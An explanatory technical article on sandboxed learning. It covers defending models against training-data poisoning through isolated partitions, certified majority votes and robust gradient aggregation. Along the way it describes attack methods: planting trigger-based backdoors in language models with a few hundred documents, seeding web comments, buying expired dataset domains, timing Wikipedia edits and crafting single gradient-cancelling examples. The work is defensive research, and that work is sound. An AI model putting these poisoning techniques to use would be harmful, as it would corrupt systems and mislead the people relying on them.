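# Sandboxed learning: training on isolated data partitions to limit data poisoning

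## Data poisoning and the idea of isolating sources

Sandboxed learning is a way of training machine-learning models on data from many suppliers when the trainer cannot vouch for all of them. The trainer keeps data from different suppliers apart during training, so that a corrupt supplier can influence only part of the finished system. This is a defence against data poisoning, in which somebody adds, changes or removes training data to alter how the trained model behaves. It is of most interest when strangers supply the data, as with a spam filter trained on users' mail or a language model trained on the public web.

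### Training on a common pool

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line y = ax has one parameter, the slope a, while a large language model has billions. Ordinary training pools all the examples and searches for the parameter values with the lowest total error, usually by gradient descent. For each example, the computer calculates a gradient, which describes how changing the parameters would increase the error on that example fastest. It averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Each example therefore pulls the parameters towards values that reduce its own error, and training settles where these pulls cancel and the average gradient is zero.

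This procedure treats all examples the same way, regardless of their source. Each step uses an average of the examples' gradients and can change every parameter. A single example can therefore affect every parameter in the model, including those that shape its answers to unrelated inputs.

### Poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against programs that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how the spam attack worked. The attacker sent spam full of words from legitimate email, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to score real messages as junk. The paper also notes that training sets are unusual in computer security because the people who build them invite outsiders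 to contribute data, whereas most systems keep outsiders away with firewalls and passwords.

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. It appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a large language model's training data, which for a big model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger,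 then gibberish. At every model size, 100 documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads).

Gibberish output is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant. In a second set of experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. Still, these results give little reason to hope that a large volume of clean data would dilute the poison.

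Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely an outsider who can only post public comments is to get poisoned documents into a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much language-model training data, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting comments, without posting any on live sites. About 72% of the simulated comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot to do by hand but manageable with a script.

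An attacker who gets text into the training set also needs its effect to survive later training. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them the standard follow-up training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. Other planted behaviours seem to last better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which behaviours planted in the first stage of training survived the later stages. It examines the harder case of a backdoor that makes an AI agent carry out an action rather than write text.

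### One bad point in a pool of three

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a trainer wants to fit y = ax and has two clean examples, both with x = 1 and y = 2. The best slope is 2. An attacker then adds a third example with x = 4 and y = −1.

Under the usual squared-error measure, the gradient of an example is (ax − y)x. At a = 0, each of the two honest examples has gradient (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, for a total of −4. The attacker's example has gradient (0 + 1) × 4 = 4. The gradients sum to zero, so a = 0 minimises the pooled error, and the trained model predicts zero for every input even though two thirds of its data are honest and agree perfectly.

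The attacker could have picked any other slope. At a = 10, for example, the honest gradients add up to 2 × (10 − 2) = 16, so the attacker needs an example whose gradient there is −16, such as x = −16, y = −161.

Hoang (2024) states the general version, called the gradient inversion lemma, in *The poison of dimensionality*. By this lemma, for any parameter values and any desired gradient, some example produces exactly that gradient. For linear regression, let α be the list of parameter values at which the attacker wants the gradient g. The attacker submits an example with features x = g and label y = α·g − 1, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model's prediction α·x then exceeds the label by exactly 1, so the gradient (α·x − y)x equals g.

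Hoang's Proposition 1 follows from the lemma. The attacker chooses a target model, adds up the honest gradients at that target, and submits one example whose gradient is the negative of the sum. All the pulls cancel at the target, and training settles there. The number of parameters makes no difference: in a linear model with a million of them, one example sets all million. Hoang calls this arbitrary model manipulation, the attacker's ability to make training settle on any parameters it chooses. (The printed proof has the poison cancel the average of the honest gradients. Since the poison is one example among many, it has to cancel their sum, and with that correction the linear result stands.)

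Hoang claims the same for logistic regression, the standard simple model for yes/no labels. But with labels of 0 and 1, the printed formula does not give the claimed gradient, and there are gradients that no single example can produce. For instance, in a model with one parameter, set to 1, no example has a gradient of −1. An attacker may therefore need several poisons, whereas one is enough for linear regression.

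The result also assumes that the attacker can submit any numbers. With a thousand honest examples at (1, 2), dragging the slope to zero takes a point like (2000, −1), which a crude range check would reject. Hoang notes the same about images, whose pixel values must lie between 0 and 255. Such limits prevent a single example from taking total control, but an attacker can still spread the pull over many milder examples. The proof also relies on an error surface with a single valley, which neural networks lack. For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments such as the one by Souly and colleagues.

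### Splitting the pool

The trainer can also put each of the same three examples in its own partition. Partitions are non-overlapping pieces of the training data, and a partition that the trainer keeps isolated during training is a sandbox. The trainer fits a separate line to each one. The two honest partitions each give a slope of 2, and the attacker's gives −1/4 = −0.25. The median of the three slopes is still 2, so the attacker has not changed the combined answer despite completely controlling the third model.

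The split protects the answer only when it is paired with a suitable aggregation rule, the rule that combines the separate results into one. The average of the three slopes is 1.25, but an attacker who submits (1, −4) instead pulls it down to 0. Unlike an average, a median or a majority vote can ignore a minority of extreme values. With three partitions, this protection fails once the attacker controls two.

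Real data are noisy, so a model trained on a third of them will usually be worse than one trained on all of them. The example doesn't show this drawback of isolation because its unpoisoned points agree perfectly.

### Separate models, or separate gradients

The three lines are a small example of the first main form of sandboxed learning. The trainer divides the data into partitions, trains one base model on each, and has the models vote on every answer as an ensemble. Levine and Feizi (2020) built image classifiers this way in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They observed that adding or removing one training example changes only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by a wide enough margin, a few changed votes cannot overturn it.

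That reasoning yields a certificate, a proven lower bound on how much training data, or how many sources, an attacker must corrupt to change a given output. The certificate is different for each input. If the ensemble is nearly unanimous on one photograph and evenly split on the next, the first prediction is much harder to change. The bound holds however clever the attacker is, because a base model trained on a corrupted partition has only one vote, whatever the attacker makes it predict.

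The second form keeps a single shared model and isolates the sources one step earlier, at the gradient. A source is whoever supplied a set of examples and could corrupt all of them, such as a person, an account, a website or an organisation. Each training step computes one gradient per source and combines these gradients with a robust aggregation rule instead of averaging them. Hoang calls this source-based learning. A source that uploads a million bad examples still contributes only one gradient, so the effect of poisoning depends on the share of sources that are bad rather than the volume of data they send.

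The three points also illustrate this form. At any slope a, each honest source has gradient a − 2, and the attacker's has gradient 16a + 4. The average gradient is zero at a = 0, as before. The median is always a − 2 because two of the three gradients equal it, so gradient descent with the median ends at the honest slope, a = 2.

Both forms give the right answer here, but they isolate the attacker to different degrees. In the ensemble, the damage stays inside one base model, which the trainer can discard. In a shared model, every source affects the same parameters, and any malicious influence that gets past the aggregation rule stays in them. If most sources are honest, a median of single numbers lies within the range of the honest values. But that range is wide when honest sources disagree, and an attacker can shift the result within it at every step. A limit on each gradient is therefore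 weaker than a limit on the trained model, and Hoang's main theorem shows that, for models with enough parameters, attackers can exploit the difference to choose where training settles.

### Where the idea and the name came from

The voting form grew out of bagging, an older technique that trains each member of an ensemble on a random resample of the data. In *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, so bagging, which was known to reduce the influence of outliers, should also help against poisoning. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and a system for detecting web intrusions, and described the results as preliminary but very promising. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) classes this early work as robust training, which covers defences that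 try to limit the influence of malicious samples while the model learns. The evidence was only empirical, however, and because bagging's resamples overlap, one bad example can appear in several of them and corrupt several members of the ensemble.

Levine and Feizi removed the overlap between training subsets, which gave them an exact guarantee. They believed this was the first certificate against an attacker who can insert or delete arbitrary training examples. A concurrent 2020 paper by Jia and colleagues derived certificates from ordinary bagging, but these hold only with high probability.

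Work on the shared-model form began with a worry about unreliable computers. Large training runs divide the work among many machines, and engineers call a machine Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including deliberate sabotage. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted sum of the machines' gradients can withstand even one Byzantine machine. As in the three-point example, the bad machine can send a vector that cancels the others and leaves the total the attacker wants. Their replacement, Krum, picks the one proposed gradient that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. It tolerates f bad machines out of n as long as 2f + 2 < n and the honest gradients are not too noisy. Researchers are still refining the rule, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) studies a variant named MultiKrum. To apply this work to poisoned data, one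 treats each data source as a machine.

The phrase "sandboxed learning" comes from Hoang's paper, which describes source-based learning as putting each source's data in a "separate sandbox". Hoang uses the phrase for the shared model, but it suits the voting ensembles at least as well, since their partitions stay apart throughout training.

In computer security, a sandbox usually means a confined space for running untrusted code, rather than an isolated data partition. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes CITADEL++, a training system with a sandbox of this kind. It runs the model owner's data-handling code in processes with their own isolated file system and network, so that the code cannot leak the data it processes. This confinement does not prevent poisoning. A perfectly confined program that fits a line through the origin to (1,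 2), (1, 2) and the poisoned point (4, −1) still returns a slope of zero. Separate partitions also do not help a trainer whose machine is running the attacker's code, since that code could rewrite all the partitions at once.

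## Choosing what goes into each partition

The poisoning budget is the number of items the trainer assumes an attacker can corrupt. Before dividing any data, the trainer has to decide whether to count single examples or whole sources, depending on which one limits the attacker. An example-level budget suits a labelling project in which a few wrong answers slip past review. A source-level budget suits the web, or a platform with user accounts, where someone who controls a site can usually add a thousand documents as easily as one.

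### Counting examples or counting sources

Levine and Feizi's voting method uses an example-level budget and assigns each training example to a partition by a hash, a fixed calculation that turns any piece of data into a number with no visible pattern. The partition is the remainder after dividing that number by k, the number of partitions. Any deterministic hash will work, though one that produces partitions of similar size is better.

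Editing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion. It can change two partitions rather than one, because the new version has a new hash and may be assigned to a different partition. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which extends the method, gives 2/k as the most that one poisoned example can reduce the lead, measured in vote shares, because the leading answer loses one of the k votes and a rival gains it. With 100 partitions, the lead shrinks by at most two percentage points.

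Suppose one source uploads 500 poisoned documents and the trainer hashes each document into one of 100 partitions. The probability that any one document is not assigned to a given partition is 0.99, so the probability that none of the 500 are is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. On average, the poison reaches 100 × (1 − 0.99^500) partitions, or about 99. If the trainer hashes the name of the source instead, all 500 documents go into the same partition.

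The attacker needs fewer than 500 documents. By the same formula, 69 reach half the partitions on average. An attacker who knows the hash can reach 51 partitions with 51 documents by rewording each one until the hash assigns it to a new partition.

A base model trained on a partition that contains poison may still vote correctly. Five hundred poisoned documents spread over 100 partitions is only about five each, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to plant their gibberish backdoor. Hashing by example might therefore dilute this particular attack until it fails. But another attack may need only one document per partition, so a certificate has to treat every partition the poison reaches as lost. With 99 of 100 votes in doubt, it can't guarantee anything. Partitioning by source concentrates the poison, so one base model probably does learn the backdoor, but the other 99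 can outvote it.

### Keeping one source from moving another

A poisoned source affects only one partition only if the attacker's data cannot change which partitions other people's data go into. Suppose the trainer sorts 100 documents alphabetically and cuts the list into ten blocks. An attacker who adds one document at the top pushes one document across each boundary, which changes all ten partitions.

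*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the condition for partitioning data whose items depend on one another, such as the nodes and links of a network. An item's partition must not depend on the value of any other item that the attacker could poison. The method assigns each link to a partition by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins. The number of partitions one poisoned item can affect depends on the hash, so the trainer has to work out that number and use it to convert the attacker's budget of poisoned items into a number of affected partitions.

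Ordinary data preparation easily breaks this condition. If the trainer groups documents by similarity, new documents can change how existing ones are grouped. If the trainer places each source in whichever partition is currently smallest, a source that doubles in size can change where all later sources go. Removing duplicates across the whole collection is also risky. An attacker can copy a legitimate page, and if the trainer keeps the copy, it will delete the original from its partition.

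The safe procedure is to assign each source to a partition using only a hash of its name, and to run any filtering that compares documents separately within each partition. The resulting partitions are uneven in size, and some duplicates remain across them.

### What source labels make possible

There is a theoretical reason to record who supplied which data. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) examines when a learner with enough data can, with high probability, get arbitrarily close to the best available model. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Earlier work had shown that if an attacker can corrupt each example in a pooled dataset with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), however large the dataset. With 10% corruption, that limit is about 11%.

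Konstantinov and colleagues considered N sources that supply m examples each. The honest sources draw from the same distribution, while the attacker sees everything and completely rewrites a share α of the sources. The researchers proved that if α is below one half, the gap to the best model shrinks to zero as m grows.

For each pair of sources, their algorithm searches for the model whose average error differs most between the two, and uses that difference as the distance between them. It keeps every source that is close to at least half of the others, merges those sources and trains on them in the usual way. Since corrupt sources are a minority, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source. A corrupt source can therefore stay in only if its data raise average error only slightly.

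Leaving out constants and logarithms, the remaining gap is 1/√(km) + α/√m, where k is the number of honest sources. If ten of 100 sources are corrupt and each source has 10,000 examples, the two terms are about 0.001 each and total 0.002, while an honest source training alone gets 1/√m = 0.01. These figures show how the gap scales and don't predict actual error rates, but they suggest that honest contributors gain from sharing data even when some partners are malicious.

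This works because the trainer knows which source each example came from, not only because an attacker confined to certain sources is weaker than one who can pick examples freely. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that if the trainer first merges the data from all sources, then for some data the same confined attacker can, with probability above 1/20, keep the error above α/(8(1 − α)), whatever robust algorithm the trainer runs on the merged data. For α = 0.1 that is about 1.4%, and more data will not lower it.

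They also proved that adding more sources can't make up for having too little data per source. For some data, any learner can end up with an error above α/(8m), where α is the fraction of corrupt sources and m is the number of examples per source, no matter how many sources there are. With 10% of sources corrupt, this bound is 1.25% for one example per source and 0.0125% for 100. This matters when treating every user account as a source, since most accounts supply very little data.

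The theoretical analysis does not account for computation, and its search over all models requires a lot of it for anything large. It also assumes more agreement among honest sources than there usually is. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, call it very unrealistic to assume that all honest users label alike in areas such as content moderation, and they warn that removing outliers there can mean ignoring minorities' views.

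A more serious limitation for poisoning is that the guarantee covers only average error on clean data. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary data does not increase that average, so the guarantee does not rule it out. A voting certificate does cover backdoors, because it applies to each input separately, whether or not the input contains a trigger.

### Comparing sources with trusted data

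A trainer who has a small dataset known to be clean can do without the honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the distance d_i between each source i and the trusted data, using the same kind of worst-case difference in error. They then choose weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i d_i + λ √(Σ w_i²/m_i),

where m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight in proportion to size: two equally close sources with 900 and 100 examples get weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if there are no others. A very large λ gives ordinary pooling, while a λ near zero puts all the weight on the closest source. The trainer tunes λ on the trusted data.

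Konstantinov and Lampert tested this on reviews of 957 Amazon products, treating each product as a source with 100 reviews. The products differed, but nobody had poisoned the data. Their weighting misclassified 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for pooling all the reviews. Training a separate model per product and taking the median of their predictions did worst of these, at 32.5%. This result gives an idea of how much accuracy isolation can lose when sources are small and unlike one another.

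A second experiment corrupted up to all 59 image sources, for instance by shuffling labels or blurring pictures. With ten corrupt sources, the weighting usually tied with the median of separate models. With 50 corrupt, it did significantly better than the median in 504 of 510 comparisons, as expected when most of the median's inputs are bad.

Shuffled labels and blurred pictures are crude forms of damage, though, and a careful attacker would send mostly good data. If 1% of a source's examples are poisoned, the average error of any classifier on that source changes by at most one percentage point, so the source still looks close to the trusted data and keeps most of its weight. The method is well suited to finding poor suppliers but offers little protection against a small backdoor. Because it trains one model on the weighted pool, it also doesn't provide the kind of certificate that voting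 does.

### When one attacker is many sources

A source-level budget limits an attacker only if creating a new source takes money or effort, and on many platforms it takes almost none. An attacker who posts those 500 documents from 500 accounts gets them into about 99 partitions again, even though the trainer hashes by account. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

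Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that safe learning requires cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. A signature ties data to a digital key, so it limits an attacker only if a second key is hard to get, for example because the platform checks identity documents. Such checks drive away honest people who want to stay anonymous. Verified users can also poison the data, since companies, activists and politicians all have reasons to push a recommendation system their way, so the trainer still has to allow for some of them acting in bad faith.

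The domain name is the obvious way to identify a source on the web, but it can divide text too finely or too coarsely. One owner can run hundreds of domains. Grouping sites by registered owner or hosting account will catch owners who are careless about hiding the connection, but it also lumps together honest sites that happen to share a host. A single domain can also carry text from thousands of people. The comment-planting scheme that Graf and colleagues simulated would put poison on honest sites' pages, and an attacker who comments on enough of them could reach nearly every partition without owning any domains. The trainer can strip out comments, which also removes the good ones, or treat each commenter as a source, which brings back the problem of fake accounts.

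A domain can also change owners after a dataset lists it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images. When a listed domain expires, anybody can buy it and serve different images under the old captions. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

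To check that people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anybody had used the attack.

In a partitioned system, each domain an attacker buys gives them one more source, with the old owner's name and reputation. A certificate against ten corrupt domains therefore adds roughly the price of ten suitable domains to the cost of an attack.

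Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every image alongside its address, so that the downloader can discard any file that no longer matches. This stops the swap completely, but resizing or re-encoding a picture also changes its hash. When they rechecked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched, so the check would discard 62% of the surviving pictures. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can craft images that fool it. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the curator listed it.

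### Large sources, small sources and missing classes

Partitioning by source can produce very unequal partitions, even when every source is honest. Suppose one website supplies 30% of the data and the trainer wants 100 partitions. If the whole site goes into one partition, 30% of the data gets a single vote, and the other 99 base models train on about 0.7% each. Splitting the site over 30 partitions restores the balance, but a corrupt site would then control 30 votes, and the certificate has to account for that. The trainer can also cap the site at 1% of the original collection, which discards most of its data. Splitting seems reasonable if the trainer can vouch for the source, and a cap seems reasonable otherwise.

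Small sources need to be grouped, because a base model trained on one person's twelve posts is useless. Hashing source names into a modest number of partitions does this automatically. Each corrupt source still reaches only one partition, but it spoils that whole partition. If 5% of sources are corrupt and each partition holds ten sources, about 40% of partitions (1 − 0.95^10) contain at least one corrupt source. With twenty sources per partition, about 64% do, and a majority vote is no longer safe. Larger partitions therefore make better base models, but the vote tolerates a smaller share of corrupt sources.

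Some sources also lack whole classes. A partition built from three car forums may contain no birds, whereas hashing individual examples gives every partition a random mixture. A base model trained without birds cannot vote for one. If 60 of 100 partitions contain herons, "heron" can get at most 60 votes. If it gets all 60 and the other 40 models choose "stork", the lead is 20, and an attacker needs to poison only ten partitions to force a tie. If only 40 partitions contain herons, the ensemble can get the answer wrong even without an attacker. Grouping more sources into each partition helps here as well, but again leaves fewer models to vote.

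### Partitioning by time

When data was posted is harder to fake than who posted it. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) observe that an attacker can often pose as many users or post unlimited documents, but cannot backdate them. They therefore limit when the attacker can add or remove examples, but not how many. An attack's duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last, and its earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began.

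Temporal aggregation defends against poisoning by training one base model per period, such as a month, on the data from the latest n periods. The k newest models then vote. An attack that lasts τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 of them. If k = 24, a six-month attack can affect up to 6 models when n = 1 and up to 17 when n = 12, because a larger n means each month's data is used to train more models.

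Wang and Feizi tested this by training models to sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% correctly. With n = 1 and k = 24, the ensemble lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of test headlines, it also had guarantees against attacks lasting up to six to nine months or starting up to eight to eleven months earlier. The guarantees don't cover the text encoder, a pre-trained language model that all the base models shared, so poison in its training data could affect every vote.

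Partitioning by month adds little training work for a company that already retrains every month, since it can keep the old models and add one. Training on the last twelve months instead of just the last one cut accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, presumably because the news had changed, but raised accuracy on college stories from 42% to 57%. Most categories appeared in only some of the months, so partitioning by month also leaves some partitions with missing classes.

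Partitioning by time works best against attackers who can act only briefly. On Wikipedia, for example, vandals' edits often last only minutes. But Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot before anyone reversed the edits. They suggest holding each snapshot back and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, provided that moderators can recognise the poison.

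Partitioning by date fails if an attacker posts a little poison every month for two years, since no recent period is clean. It also fails if an attacker can get around the timestamps. For example, a dataset of web addresses may list a picture under 2021 even though the domain's new owner replaced it last week, which would let new poison into an old partition. The trainer should therefore date each file by when someone trustworthy first stored its contents, not by the date in the dataset.

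## Training separate models and certifying their majority vote

Once the data is partitioned, the voting form of sandboxed learning needs little else. The standard version is Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, and several later defences reuse its proof.

### From hash to vote

The method applies to classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list of classes. It has four steps:

1. Hash each training example into one of k partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi's hash was simply the sum of the pixel values.
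2. Train one base model on each partition, without access to the others.
3. Show a new input to all k base models and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in the list of classes.

The tie-breaking rule can be any fixed rule, but it can't be random. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that breaking ties at random would invalidate the guarantee, since the same votes could then produce different answers.

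### The certificate and its proof

Suppose class c wins with n_c votes. For every other class, take its number of votes and add 1 if it comes before c in the list, because it would then win a tie. Call the largest of these totals r. By Levine and Feizi's Theorem 1, the certificate for this input is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − r)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If an attacker inserts and deletes no more than ρ training examples in total, the ensemble still returns c.

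For example, suppose 50 base models classify a photograph, and 30 vote for "heron", 14 for "stork" and 6 for "crane". If "heron" comes before "stork" in the list, r is 14 and the certificate is (30 − 14)/2 = 8. If "stork" comes first, r is 15 and the certificate is (30 − 15)/2 = 7.5, rounded down to 7. In the worst case, an attacker who changes eight votes switches them all from "heron" to "stork". That ties the vote at 22 each, and "heron" wins only if it comes before "stork" in the list. If the attacker switches a ninth vote, "stork" wins 23 to 21.

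The proof starts from the fact that inserting or deleting an example changes only one partition. The other k − 1 base models train on the same data as before, so if training is deterministic (the same data always produce the same model), their votes don't change. So ρ insertions and deletions change at most ρ votes. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the winner, c, and a rival by at most two, so ρ changes narrow it by at most 2ρ. The formula sets ρ so that c is still ahead or wins the tie.

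This argument holds for any kind of base model. The models can be neural networks or decision trees, and the trainer can even use different algorithms on different partitions. To be this general, the proof has to be pessimistic and allow for a single bad example changing a base model's vote. If one example really can do this, the bound is exact, and an attacker can change the ensemble's prediction by inserting nine examples, one into each of nine partitions whose models vote "heron".

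The trainer has to count votes from models trained on the data at hand, which may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds because the theorem compares any two training sets, and neither has to be clean. If the data at hand differ from the clean data by at most eight insertions and deletions, an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have answered "heron". That answer could still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which counts only test inputs that the ensemble both answers correctly and certifies.

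If a backdoor attacker adds a trigger to the photograph, the certificate guarantees only that the ensemble's answer matches the one a clean ensemble would give for the photograph with the trigger. A sticker that hides the bird's head could make a clean ensemble misclassify the photograph too. Small triggers rarely have that effect, and Cao and colleagues measured similar certified accuracy with and without them.

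A similar method works for predicting numbers instead of classes. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) take the median of the base models' predictions and certify that it does not exceed a chosen limit. If there are T base models, with T odd, and v of them predict a value within the limit, the median stays within it as long as at most v − (T + 1)/2 models change. For example, if 51 models estimate the price of a house and 40 of them put it at £300,000 or less, changing any 14 partitions cannot push the median above £300,000.

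### What counts as one change

Because editing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, a certificate of 8 covers eight inserted photographs but only four retouched ones.

If the hash ignores labels, as a sum of pixel values does, changing a photograph's label leaves it in the same partition and affects only one base model. Levine and Feizi's theorem still counts this as two changes, but the reasoning behind it supports counting one.

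If the trainer hashes source names instead of examples, the same proof holds with "source" in place of "example", so corrupting any eight sources can't change the winner of the 30–14–6 vote. Altering data in place no longer counts twice, because an attacker who takes over an existing source and rewrites all its data doesn't change its name, so the source stays in the same partition. A source that could change its name would count twice, because it would leave one partition and enter another.

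Cao and colleagues proved this version for federated learning, in which many phones or organisations (the clients) train a model together without sharing their data. Their system assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, which the client cannot change after registering. It then trains one model per group and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they divided among 1,000 simulated clients in 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, the system had a certified accuracy of 81%. When they gave the clients unequal mixtures of digits, which is closer to how real users differ, the certified accuracy was at most 74%. A single shared model trained by ordinary averaging had a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client.

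The groups in this experiment averaged only two clients each. The 100 malicious clients could corrupt at most 100 of the 500 groups, which left at least 400 votes unaffected. The certificate was strong mostly because digits are easy enough to learn from two clients' data.

### Keeping the partitions isolated in code

The proof holds only if an unchanged partition always produces exactly the same base model. Ordinary training code breaks this requirement in several small ways.

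Randomness is the most obvious reason that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Neural networks start from random parameters and usually see their training examples in random order. The trainer can make both repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. This may not be enough on graphics processors, where parallel additions can finish in a different order on each run and so round differently. The trainer may also have to use slower, deterministic routines.

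Levine and Feizi used each partition's number as its seed. Giving every partition the same seed would be equally valid, but it tends to make the base models fail on the same inputs. In one MNIST experiment with 3,000 partitions, using different seeds lowered the base models' average accuracy from 59.33% to 57.65% but raised the ensemble's from 91.60% to 93.90%. Levine and Feizi suspect that a shared seed crops the training images in the same pattern in every partition, which gives all the models the same bias.

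The order of the data also matters. Adding files to a collection can change the order in which a program reads the rest, even if they stay in the same partitions. Sorting the examples within each partition before training fixes this. Comparing images pixel by pixel is slow, so Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, sort them by hash instead. The hash must almost never give two images the same value. Theirs multiplies each pixel by a random weight chosen in advance, adds up the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With two such hashes per image, the chance of any clash among 1.28 million images is about 10⁻¹⁷.

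The certificate never relied on the hash to stop an attacker from steering poison into a chosen partition, since the proof already covers an attacker who picks which partitions to hit. Wang and Feizi also wanted to correct a misunderstanding among some researchers, who had assumed that such steering was easy because the original hash was only a sum of pixels. The new hash makes it harder.

Statistics calculated from the whole collection are easier to overlook. Image models usually train on normalised pixels, which are calculated by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If these constants are calculated from all the data, one inserted image slightly changes the input to every base model, so the partitions are no longer isolated. Levine and Feizi found this flaw in the published code they were adapting, and changed it to calculate the constants separately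 for each partition.

A vocabulary compiled from all the documents, or a learning rate tuned on the pooled data, can also let poisoned examples influence models outside their own partition. So can the number of partitions, k. If the trainer sets k to the size of the dataset divided by 50, an attacker who adds 50 examples changes k, and with it the assignment of examples throughout the dataset. A pretrained component shared by all the base models is a much larger source of this influence.

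### How many partitions to use

Even if all k base models agree, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, because changing half the votes is enough to produce a tie. More partitions raise this limit but leave less data for each base model, which makes the models less accurate and their votes more divided.

Levine and Feizi measured both effects in 2020 on three image datasets: MNIST (60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes). They trained a small neural network from scratch on every partition. Their median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%, meaning that half of the test images are correctly classified and safe against an attack of that size.

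| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Images per partition | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate | Ceiling (k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 500 |
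| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 50 |

On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raised the ceiling by 900 but the median certificate by only 61, and it lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions raised the ceiling but lowered both accuracy and the median certificate. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble classified fewer than half of the images correctly, so it had no median certificate. Each model in that ensemble trained on about 50 images, the same number as with 1,200 partitions of MNIST, which is enough to learn a fair amount about handwritten digits but very little about photographs.

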